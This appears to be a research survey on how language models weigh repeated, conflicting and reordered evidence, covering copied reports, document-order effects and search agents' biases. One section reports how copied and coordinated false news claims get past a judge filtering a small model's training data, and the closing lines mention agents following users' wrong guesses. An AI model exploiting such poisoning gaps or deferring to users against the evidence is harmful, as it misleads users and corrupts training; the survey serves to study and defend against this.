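If the error in a document and the error in reading it each have a variance of 1, a single reading has a total variance of 2. Averaging four readings of the same document reduces the variance to 1.25, but it stays above 1 however many readings are added, because averaging can't remove the document's own error. Averaging one reading from each of four separate documents reduces it to 0.5. Copying a finished reading leaves the variance at 2.

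Bara tested the effect of treating estimates from the same source as independent. A small Anthropic model read short memos about fictional companies, each up to 32 times, and estimated the company's revenue on each reading. A formula combined the estimates as though they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94.0% of cases with one estimate but in only 26.3% with 32, because the extra estimates made the range much narrower without making the combined estimate much more accurate.

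When Bara fixed the number of estimates at 16, the range contained the true figure 40.0% of the time if they all came from one memo and 92.7% if each came from a different memo. The number of reports therefore doesn't explain the difference. But a formula combined the estimates, so the experiment shows how much harm double counting does, not whether a language model would do it.

A second formula allowed for the shared memo and did far better, but in the worst case its range contained the truth only 85% of the time. It assumed that the model's errors were independent across readings, but they had a correlation of about 0.72, so the model often repeated its mistakes. Allowing for this brought the figure back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara added this correction after seeing the simpler formula fail, but estimated the correlation from separate data. Several copies of one model reading the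 same page may therefore provide little more evidence than one copy.

Provenance is also an imperfect guide to independence. Two reports with different recorded sources may still depend on an earlier source that nobody recorded, and people can falsify the records. Even a paraphrase may contain information its source lacks if the model that wrote it drew on knowledge from training.

### How plausible the claim already is

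Repeated reports have much less effect when they contradict a model's prior knowledge. When Metales and colleagues tested false claims about well-known facts, three copies raised acceptance from 6% to 31% in Gemini Flash, from 6% to 16% in Gemini Pro and from 7% to 24% in phi4. But prior knowledge also made the same models less likely to accept correct updates to known facts, with acceptance rising only to between 11% and 39%.

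Kawada and Kellis measured this dependence on prior knowledge more closely in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems and recorded how probable each model found various wrong answers before it saw any of them. They then told the model that a tool or the user had reported one of those answers. Google's Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common mistake 65.4% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6.4% of the time. A source that shares the model's mistakes is therefore more dangerous than one that makes as many unrelated mistakes.

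To describe the effect, Kawada and Kellis use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Their formula is:

log-odds after the message = w × log-odds before it + effect of the message

Under Bayes' rule, w, the weight on prior knowledge, is 1, because new evidence doesn't cancel what a reader already knew. In the nine models it was between 0.20 and 0.64. At a weight of 0.5, a model that had put the odds of an answer at 1 to 100 would treat them as 1 to 10 once a message arrived. The models were still more willing to accept plausible answers than implausible ones, but their prior knowledge counted for less than it should have. It usually counted for less when the answer came from a tool than when it came from the user.

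The model's preference after reading the first message explained 39% to 74% of the variation in the second message's effect, while its preference before reading either message explained at most 5%. A second message that agreed with the first also had less effect than it would have had alone. The models discounted distinct messages that a Bayesian reader would have counted in full if they were independent, so the discount is not evidence that the models recognised copying.

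The models discounted exact repeats more heavily. In Llama-3.1-8B, one tool message with a wrong answer raised the log-odds of that answer by an average of 15.5, and eight identical messages raised them by 14.9. Most of the other models also showed little further change. Two factors may explain why repeats had so little effect here when three copies had a large effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. First, an increase of 15.5 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about five million, so after one message there was little room for repeats to change the written answer. Second, the repeats came from one tool, whereas the copied news reports named different outlets, and Llama 3.2 also ignored copies from a single outlet.

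Another study, by Kawada and Kellis, suggests that models may adopt an answer even when they can recognise that it is wrong. They gave 12 models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke at least one rule. Qwen3-32B rejected every solution when asked to check it, yet adopted every one when the prompt offered it as a possible answer. The other models also adopted at least 93% of the solutions they had rejected. The checking prompt allowed written reasoning, which may have made the errors easier to find. Still, a model that can identify copies when asked might count each one as independent confirmation when it answers.

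### Removing copies before the model reads them

Metales and colleagues propose removing the copies first. A detector groups linked reports into chains, and the judge receives only the earliest report from each chain. They tested this in a simulated news stream, where a judge decided which claims a small Qwen model would train on. Each copied lie had one original report and ten copies. The detector caught each copy with a probability of 92%, the rate they had measured on lightly edited reprints. The table gives the percentage of claims that each judge accepted.

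| Judge | Copied lies, all reports | Copied lies, one per chain | True claims, all reports | True claims, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| phi4 | 57 | 33 | 51 | 50 |
| Gemini Flash | 75 | 65 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemini Pro | 63 | 47 | 69 | 67 |

The filter reduced accepted lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and accepted true claims by at most 4.2 points. It helped Gemini Flash least, since that model usually accepted a single report anyway. With phi4 as the judge, the share of lies about invented people that the small model learned fell from 83% to 51%, while with Gemini Flash it fell from 88% to 87%.

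The copies did most of their harm by leading the judge to accept false claims. In a run with no judge, the small model learned 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim once. But using a poor judge can be worse than accepting every claim. Only 25% of all the claims were false, but 41% of those Llama accepted were false when it saw every report, and 33% were still false with the filter.

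Simple counting worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. A rule that required two chains still let in 57% of the copied lies, because the detector had a 57% chance of missing at least one of the ten copies, and a missed copy looked like a second source. This rule also blocked every true claim that came from a single source.

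### Reworded copies and coordinated lies

The text detector can miss copies that a language model has rewritten. When Phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash each rewrote 200 articles, the detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test that compares names, dates, numbers and quotations. A later report counts as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items in it are new.

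The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, or 74% when phi4 had instructions to invent extra details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports about the same event. But it caught just 17% of pairs of different articles that people had written from the same source. Journalists who rework an agency story or press release often add names and figures, so the test detects machine rewriting much better than it detects shared origins in general.

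Metales and colleagues then inserted a sentence with the claim into each of 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The table shows the percentage of claims accepted before and after filtering.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, filtered | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Lies in rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
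| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Lies from coordinated sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True claims | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those groups of articles. The result for rewrites doesn't have this problem, but it rests on only 20 sets, all written by phi4. In these sets the detector's misses were concentrated in a few stories, so the judge received most lies as a single report. If the misses had been spread evenly, far more lies would have seemed to have a second source. In an earlier simulation that assumed an even spread, phi4 still accepted 41% of the reworded lies.

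Removing copies from the real articles lowered Llama's acceptance of true claims by 10 points, compared with 2.4 for phi4. The copies had led Llama to accept true claims as well as false ones. Removing them corrected the evidence but left too little for Llama to accept some true claims. A judge that can wait for another source would handle such claims better than one that must accept or reject them at once.

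The filter did nothing against coordinated lies. In that test, two separate outlets agreed to publish the same false claim but wrote their own articles, so there was no copy to remove and their reports looked like independent confirmation. Ownership records, agency credits and publication times might expose some of these connections. A system should give more weight to separate origins, but Bara points out that this will give people who spread false claims more reason to fake separate origins.

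## Does the order of documents in a prompt change the answer?

Swapping two conflicting documents in a prompt should leave the answer unchanged unless their order carries information. The answer often does change, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a document influences it more when it comes first or last.

### Two health pages in either order

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether exercise can lower cholesterol. Each question came with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. The prompt gave the question first, then the pages, and the model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. All figures in the table are percentages.

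| Model | Accuracy, no pages | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, wrong page first | Answers changed by reversing pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 25.1 |
| Meditron3-8B | 83.4 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-4 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 86.6 | 72.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 91.1 | 75.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 11.4 |

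All six models did better with the correct page first, by 11.1 points on average, although the 2.1-point difference for Qwen3.5-9B could be due to chance. With the wrong page first, every model did worse than it had with no pages.

Because there are only two possible answers, a model that changed its answer sided with the first page both times or with the last page both times. The table's figures imply that Qwen3-8B sided with the first page both times on about 16% of questions and with the last on fewer than 1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the implied figures were about 17% and 8%, so a model that leans towards the first page on average can still follow the last one fairly often. Qwen3.5-9B had almost no overall lean (7% and 5%), but the order still changed its answer on one question in nine.

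Some of these changes involved large shifts in probability. On the cholesterol question, Qwen3-8B's probability for "yes" fell from almost 100% with the correct page first to almost 0% with the wrong page first.

### The same disagreement in different words

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) measured how much the effect of document order depends on wording. Google's small Gemma 4-e4b read two short notes that recommended different things, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and then had to choose between the two words. Fitch tested 13 such pairs in ten prompt styles.

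A model may prefer "Waterfall" whatever the notes recommend, so Fitch ran each pair in four versions, swapping which note came first and which note recommended which word. The measure uses the log-odds of "Waterfall" over "Agile":

position effect = ½ × (average log-odds with "Waterfall" last − average log-odds with "Waterfall" first)

Any built-in bias toward "Waterfall" raises both averages equally, so it cancels out. A negative result means primacy. Fitch reports the effect in nats, the unit of natural-log odds. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

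The model showed primacy in all ten styles, favoring the word in the first note by 0.172 to 0.884 nats. If the model would otherwise choose each word half the time, the weakest effect raises the chance of choosing the first note's word to 54%, and the strongest raises it to 71%. Fitch concludes that the size of the effect is a property of the prompt's template rather than of the model, and that nobody should quote it from a single template.

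The effect was strongest when the notes were identical except for the recommended word, and weakest when they were worded differently and had headings that described their sources. Fitch averaged the results for differently worded notes over both ways of assigning the wordings, which was impossible for identical notes. This averaging may have made the effects of differently worded notes look smaller, but it can't explain all of the variation. Two of the styles with differently worded notes and source headings had effects of 0.172 and 0.482 nats, even though they differed mainly in whether one note put "is" directly before its answer.

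Removing a repeated phrase such as "is Agile" strengthened primacy by 0.4 nats under neutral headings and made no reliable difference under headings that described the source. Fitch had suspected that the model was mechanically copying the answer from the phrase, in which case removing it should have weakened primacy.

The way the notes were described affected the model's answer more than their order did. In one style of prompt, the headings and sentences presented one note as an official guideline and the other as a team update. The model favoured the update by 1.054 nats and the first note by 0.265, or probabilities of about 74% and 57%. A reader might have good reason to prefer the update, since it could replace the guideline, but has no such reason to prefer whichever note comes first. This ratio of about four to one comes from one model and one style of prompt, so it may not hold elsewhere.

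### One telling result among ten

Real prompts often contain more than two documents, and models may neglect those in the middle. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) cites *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu and colleagues, for the finding that models perform worse when the information they need is in the middle of a long context.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested newer models on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a particular cell type. Each prompt contained one highly relevant experimental result that supported the hypothesis and nine neutral ones. The researchers put the supporting result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, kept the others in the same order, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

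The researchers used decibans, a unit of log-odds, to measure changes in the model's probability. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, and a nat is about 4.3 decibans. The table shows how much more the telling result moved the probability when it was in position 1 than it did on average in the other three positions. The researchers made Ibis0 by training Qwen3-30B to give better probabilities. Its classifier version outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text.

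| Model | Written reasoning | Advantage of first position (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | No | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Ibis0 | No | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0 | Yes | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

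These effects are small. The largest would raise a probability of 50% to about 56%, and Claude Opus 5's slight preference for later positions would lower it to about 48%. Even the weakest effect in Fitch's study is larger, at about 1.5 decibans for the full difference between first and last place. The neutral results may explain part of this gap, because they gave the telling result no rival, whereas moving one note to the front in Fitch's prompts also moved its rival to the back. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would handle two documents that contradict each other.

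Written reasoning reduced the advantage of the first position by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0, though the interval for Qwen3 only just excludes zero. Igoe and colleagues accurately describe this as a reduction in primacy bias, but reasoning did not make Ibis0 less sensitive to order. It replaced the model's small preference for the first position with a slightly larger preference for later ones.

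Comparing the first position with the average of the others can also hide a preference for both the first and last positions. In Ibis0 without reasoning, the telling result had as much effect in last place as in first, which fits the older finding about the middle. Averaging over many hypotheses can hide changes in opposite directions, as happened with Qwen3.5-9B on the health questions.

### When the later source has more influence

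Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, found mostly recency effects, meaning that the source shown later had more influence on the answer. They invented a risk score that rises or falls over time and asked seven open-weight models whether it would next be above or below 0.5. The models received a series of readings and a written summary. These two sources pointed to opposite answers, and only one matched the true outcome.

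In the simplest version, both sources covered the same period and nothing showed which one was right. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a model's judgment, but a change in accuracy when the sources swap places shows that order matters. Models were generally more accurate when the correct source came last. The Qwen3 models favoured the numbers in either position, while the written summary benefited much more than the numbers did from coming last.

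Another version gave the sources different time periods, and the more recent one was always right. The models followed the stated times quite reliably, and more consistently than they followed signs that a source was corrupted or incomplete. They still generally did better when the more recent source also came later in the prompt. Gemma-2-9B was the steadiest, with high accuracy in both orders.

The order had an especially strong effect when one source was a forecast from an external tool. The forecast was always wrong, although the prompt said the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see. When the observations came first and the forecast last, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero. Putting the observations last raised accuracy substantially. The order shouldn't matter even if a model reasonably thinks the tool knows something it doesn't, because that is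 an equally good reason to follow the forecast in either order.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, found a similar advantage for later sources when an image or a speech recording conflicted with a written description. They tested three models on images and three on speech, each with two datasets. They told the models to answer from the image or recording, then presented it and the description in either order, followed by the question.

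The models followed the image or recording more often when it came after the description, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the description was about something unrelated, swapping the order changed the results by at most 5.8 points, so the effect depended mainly on the description conflicting with the image or recording. Telling the vision models to prioritise the image if the two disagreed left the effect at 89% to 145% of its original size.

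### What decides the direction?

The experiments with conflicting sources differ in several ways that might explain why some found primacy and others recency.

| Experiment | Conflicting sources | Position of the question | Place usually favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two web pages | Before the sources | First |
| Fitch | Two short notes | After the sources | First |
| Carletti and colleagues | Text and a series of numbers | After the sources | Last |
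| Li and colleagues | Text and an image or recording | After the sources | Last |

Distance from the question doesn't by itself explain why some experiments favored the last source, because Fitch's prompts also ended with the question, closest to the last source, and they produced primacy. Document length doesn't explain the difference either, since primacy appeared both with web pages and with notes of about a sentence. Li and colleagues tested distance between the sources by inserting 64 or 256 uninformative tokens. The advantage of coming last grew in five of their six vision tests and shrank in the other, so distance can change the size of the effect, but not consistently.

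The table suggests that models favour the first of two similar texts and the last of two different kinds of source. Naphade's test with GroupQA fits this pattern, as it found a small advantage for the document that came first, but other results don't. When Li and colleagues replaced the image with a second text, the effect ranged from an 11.4-point advantage for coming first to a 55.6-point advantage for coming last. Whether Ni's misleading notes did more harm before or after the question depended on whether they included an argument, even though every note was text.

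The effect of order depends on the model. In the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B leaned towards what it read last and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B towards what it read first. The same model's preference can also differ between tests. Qwen3.5-9B showed no reliable preference for either position on the health questions. Qwen3-8B strongly favoured the first web page, yet it was also among the seven models in which Carletti and colleagues generally found a preference for later information.

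The clearest evidence comes from *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025), which adapted a psychology experiment for chatbots. In the original experiment, Solomon Asch found in 1946 that people formed a better impression of someone when a list of adjectives describing that person began with the favourable ones. Hämäläinen made 200 pairs of job candidates. The candidates in each pair were described by the same six adjectives, with the three favourable ones first for one candidate and last for the other. GPT-4o chose the candidate whose favourable adjectives came first 65.5% of the time and the other candidate 31% of the time.

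The preference reversed when GPT-4o rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5. It gave both the same rating in 67.5% of pairs, but it rated the candidate whose good qualities came last higher in 23% and lower in only 9.5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had no preference when choosing between the candidates, but it rated the one whose good qualities came last higher in 59% of pairs and lower in 1.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose, pointing out that the descriptions were the same, and gave equal ratings in 77.5% of pairs. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. But they show that changing the task can reverse which end of a list a model favours.

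The position of the instructions can also reverse the result. *Words or Vision*, an earlier study, found that a model relied more on a conflicting description when the image came last, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. In that study, the instructions and a warning about the text moved with the description. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the instructions and warning either moving with the description or staying at the top. Putting the image last reduced image-based answers by 28.6 points in the first arrangement and increased them by 9.5 points in the second.

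The direction therefore depends on the model and the form of the task, and no simple rule predicts it. Part of the preference for early documents might come from training on ranked lists in which better items appear first, but this is conjecture that these experiments don't test.

### Explanations inside the network

Most language models are transformers, which process each token by drawing on other tokens, each weighted by a mechanism called attention. A rule called the causal mask allows a token to draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the first document in a prompt without access to the second, but information from the first can affect how the model represents the second and everything after it.

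Researchers have also found "attention sinks", a few tokens, often the very first, that attract much more attention than their meaning seems to justify. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses mathematically how such preferences arise from the causal mask and from positional encodings, which give the network each token's position.

Theory gives reasons to expect both primacy and recency effects. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* describes a 2025 proof that, in simplified transformers made only of attention layers, cumulative attention concentrates on the first token as the number of layers grows. It also describes a 2026 result that a standard step for rescaling numbers inside the network favours recent tokens in the second layer. A real transformer may have both tendencies, which would help explain why information in the middle has less influence.

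Some experimental evidence points to a cause inside the network. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much each position contributed, layer by layer, as four transformers predicted the next word of short texts. Both primacy and recency appeared, and the overall pattern stayed much the same when the experimenters scrambled the words. This suggests that the pattern comes largely from the network rather than from the meaning of the text. But predicting the next word of a short text is very different from judging two conflicting documents.

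Attention isn't necessary for primacy, however. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports it in networks that instead process a sequence by updating a running summary. The paper also argues that primacy in transformers must come from the training data or the task, because transformers have no built-in representation of order apart from positional encodings. This is doubtful because the causal mask treats early and late tokens differently.

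Attention sinks are also a weak explanation for the health results. The first tokens in those prompts belonged to the instruction and the question, so extra attention to them wouldn't obviously favour the first web page. The causal mask works the same way in every prompt, so it can't by itself explain why one model favours the first source in some tasks and the last in others. Perhaps the prompt determines which of the opposing tendencies is stronger. Testing this would require changing the activity inside a network while varying the prompt, but Fitch's study, for example, recorded only the model's outputs.

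### Asking in both orders

A developer can detect the problem without knowing its cause. Li and colleagues suggest reordering the key evidence and asking again. If the answer changes, the system can review the sources, report the disagreement or ask the user for clarification.

Suppose a system had put each health question to Qwen3-8B in both orders and declined to answer whenever the two answers differed. By the figures in the table, it would have declined 16.5% of the questions and answered about 90% of the rest correctly. That is close to the model's accuracy with the correct page first, and the system wouldn't have needed to know which page was correct. The check is less useful for Llama-3.1-8B, which would have been right on only about 71% of the questions it still answered, because the check can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives in both orders.

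Relying on the model's own confidence works less well. When the wrong page came first, Han and colleagues found that keeping only the quarter of answers the model was most confident in raised accuracy by 9.7 points on average. Adding a second program that estimated which confident answers were wrong raised accuracy by another 14.4 points. But they trained this program separately for each arrangement, using examples in which the wrong page always came first. A working system wouldn't know which page was wrong, so the improvement might be smaller in practice.

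With two documents, asking in both orders doubles the number of queries. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a system could try only a small sample and might miss an order that changes the answer.

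## What changes when an agent searches for sources and keeps notes?

When a prompt contains every source, their order can only change how a model weighs them. An agent that finds its own sources also chooses what to read. A page it reads early can change what the agent searches for next, which results it opens and when it stops.

Stopping a search early can distort a conclusion even if the agent weighs every page correctly. Suppose six pages address a claim, three for and three against, and each is an independent report that is right 65% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds and reads all six should end at 50%. An agent that starts at the same odds, reads from the top of the list and stops once it is at least 75% sure either way will read only two pages if the top ones agree. It ends at 77.5% if the supporting pages are on top and 22.5% if the opposing pages are. Both figures are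 correct given the pages it read. Stopping early causes errors when something unrelated to truth puts one side on top. If pages came in random order, it would do no harm on average, because claims that the agent put at 77.5% would turn out true about that often.

### One results page in two orders

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in 1,000 small fictional worlds. Each world had a question, such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003, and 19 to 29 documents. The agent could open documents and run keyword searches, which returned up to three titles with snippets of about nine words. Each search or document opening used one call from a fixed budget.

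In the order test, each model got 200 worlds and a budget of three calls. In each world, three documents named the right person and two named a wrong one. The first results page always listed one document for each person and one neutral document. Xiao and Yu changed only which of the two rival documents came first, then measured how much more often the agent gave the wrong answer when the document naming the wrong person came first. For comparison, they gave the models all five documents in full, without any tools, and varied which kind came first.

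The first two columns of figures in the table show the rise in wrong answers, in percentage points. The last two cover only searches in which the wrong document came first.

| Model | Rise when searching | Rise with all documents supplied | Trials without a choice (%) | Opened right document (%) | Wrong after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21 | 90.5 | 66 |
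| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8 | 96.5 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53 | 79.5 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41 | 99.0 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 29.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64 | 87.9 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67 | 95.0 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14 | 82.5 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27 | 66.3 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89 | 96.0 | 4 |

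Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine of the models. Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that this order could have raised or lowered its rate. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the documents, they detected an effect only in Qwen3-Next.

MiniMax largely followed whichever document came first. Going by the figures, it gave the wrong answer in about 69% of trials when the wrong document came first and about 3% when the right one did. GLM-5's small order effect is misleading because Xiao and Yu counted a refusal to choose as not adopting the wrong answer. GLM-5 chose an answer in fewer than 9% of the trials with the wrong document first, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

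Search may make order matter more, but the comparison with reading everything is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because reading fewer documents may be enough to produce the same effect. A model given all five documents had three that supported one person and two that supported the other. A searching agent could open at most two, typically one for each side, and small influences such as order matter most when the evidence is tied. The comparison also reshuffled the remaining documents, so order was not the only thing that changed. Xiao and Yu describe the two settings as unmatched in difficulty.

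The tie also affects what counts as an error. An agent that has read one document for each person has little reason to prefer either, so declining to choose is arguably its best answer, and naming the wrong person isn't clearly poor judgment. But the agent has no reason to change its choice because of the order of two results, so the rise in wrong answers is still a fault.

With earlier versions of the search interface, Xiao and Yu again found that every model gave more wrong answers when the wrong document came first, but the size of the effect varied. Opus 5's effect was 7 points in one version and 36 in another. The documents had a median length of only 17 or 18 words, so opening one added little to the snippet. A real page might have a date, an author or an argument that could outweigh its position.

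### Unopened pages and unheeded ones

An agent can give a wrong answer because it never opened the right document or because it opened that document and disregarded it. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those 58. In the other 142 trials, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

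Opus 5 chose when to open the right document and may have done so mainly when it already had doubts, so opening more pages may not be enough to correct it. The snippets also often included the rival name, so Opus 5 had probably seen signs of a disagreement in many of the trials where it didn't look further. For MiniMax and GPT-5.6 Sol, opening the right page is clearly not enough.

Agents also leave useful pages unopened in more realistic tests. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) studied BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each question gives several clues, such as dates, places and affiliations, that together identify the answer. Agents often put all the clues into one broad query, which can return evidence for only some of them and lead the agent towards an incomplete hypothesis.

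Hamidi Rad and colleagues replaced the agent's first search with a program that splits the question into clues and searches for each separately. The program merges the results, ranks them against the whole question and gives the agent the top five documents. The agent then searches as usual. This raised accuracy from 83.1% to 90.5% with GPT-5.5, from 68.1% to 79.0% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 71.4% to 76.9% with DeepSeek-v4-pro. On 200 simpler questions, the gain was one percentage point or less.

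Most of the improvement with GPT-5.5 came from what the agent read. Its searches had already returned 94.4% of the documents containing the answers, and the new first step raised this only to 98.1%, but the share that the agent opened or cited rose from 56.1% to 75.9%. A better start helps, but the result doesn't show that early documents have special influence, because the program also gave the agent better documents. The experiment didn't test whether the same five would have helped as much halfway through, and it didn't fully examine what happens when the opening documents are misleading.

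Even with the improved start, GPT-5.5 answered 79 questions wrongly. Its search results lacked a document containing the answer in only three of these cases. In 53, such documents appeared but the agent never opened or cited one. In the other 23, it opened or cited one and still got the answer wrong.

### When order changes what gets read

The order in which an agent encounters sources can bias which evidence it gathers, before it weighs any. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 200 questions from systematic reviews of medical research. Each question came with about 16 studies, each scored from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its result. Two open-weight models searched for four rounds. The same studies appeared with either the supporting or the opposing ones first.

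When the order was reversed, the average score of the studies the agents read changed by 0.24. An agent could summarise its reading faithfully and cite every study accurately, and still produce a summary that depended on the ranking. But Xiao and colleagues scored the studies the agents opened, not the agents' written conclusions, so an agent that allowed for its one-sided reading would look no better on this measure.

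They also propose a correction in which a program predicts the score of every study, including the unread ones, then adjusts the predictions using the studies the agent read. A study the agent was unlikely to open counts for more, because it stands in for others that went unread. With the correction, the effect of order fell from 0.24 to 0.15, and the average distance from the full collection's score fell from 0.174 to 0.158. The method requires a known collection and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each document at each step. Both can be available in an audit of a closed collection, but usually not when an agent searches the open web.

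### Continuing down a dead end

An agent's context also contains its earlier searches, including the useless ones. Xiao and Yu tested the effect of useless searches with questions that take four documents to answer. One question was which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The documents that lead to the answer go through the delegation that supplied the curator, while another chain of documents leads through the organising committee to an unrelated company.

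In some trials, the experimenters filled the agent's history with ten searches along the useless chain before it began. Other trials started with no history, or with ten equally long searches on neutral subjects. The experimenters then gave the agent 12 calls and recorded whether any of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

All nine models always found the productive route when they had no history. Qwen3-Next found it 87% of the time after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead-end history, so for that model the content of the failed searches mattered far more than their length. The dead-end history lowered the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven other models and made no difference to MiniMax.

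Xiao and Yu compare this to the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing plan because of what they have already invested in it. But describing the same searches as the agent's own work or as another assistant's notes made no detectable difference, which counts against commitment as the explanation. The task's wording may explain some of the persistence. After the inserted history, the prompt told the agent to continue "from where you left off", and an agent that obeyed would naturally go further along the useless chain.

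In another test, the agents did all the searching themselves, but the results of the first five searches favoured the dead end. Opus 5 nearly always went on to a sixth search, and it found the productive route in 85% of all trials. Qwen3-Next reached a sixth search in only 12.5% of trials. When it did, it almost always changed direction, so it failed more often because it stopped early than because it stuck with the dead end.

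### Starting from a wrong answer

Users often begin with a guess. In a third set of worlds, Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess to the question: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Three documents supported each answer, but those for the right answer were better evidence because they were firsthand records from the time, while the others were later attributions.

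The agents had eight calls. The table shows how many points accuracy fell with the guess. It also shows how often the agents found and opened any evidence for the right answer, first without the guess and then with it. The last two columns show the changes, also in points, when Xiao and Yu told agents with the wrong guess to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Found counter-evidence (%) | Opened it (%) | Change in opening | Change in accuracy |
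|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

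The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna put the guessed name in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. This may reflect a bias toward confirming the guess, or it may be an ordinary way of checking the guess that works badly with this search tool. Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but opened it less often. GLM-5 opened it nearly as often as before but still followed the guess in a quarter of those trials. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

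These differences help explain why opening more counter-evidence didn't always improve accuracy. The instruction worked well for the GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3-Next, which had been missing the relevant documents. GLM-5 had already been opening them, so its improvement must have come mainly from what it did after opening them. MiniMax opened slightly more counter-evidence and became less accurate. Telling it to open at least one source for each candidate also lowered its accuracy, by 12.5 points. Xiao and Yu don't establish why. An agent that has already reached the right answer might treat an instruction to look for evidence against it as a reason to abandon it.

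The user's guess affects what an agent trusts as well as how it searches. A correct guess improved accuracy by up to 30.5 points, so part of the effect may come from agents agreeing with users.

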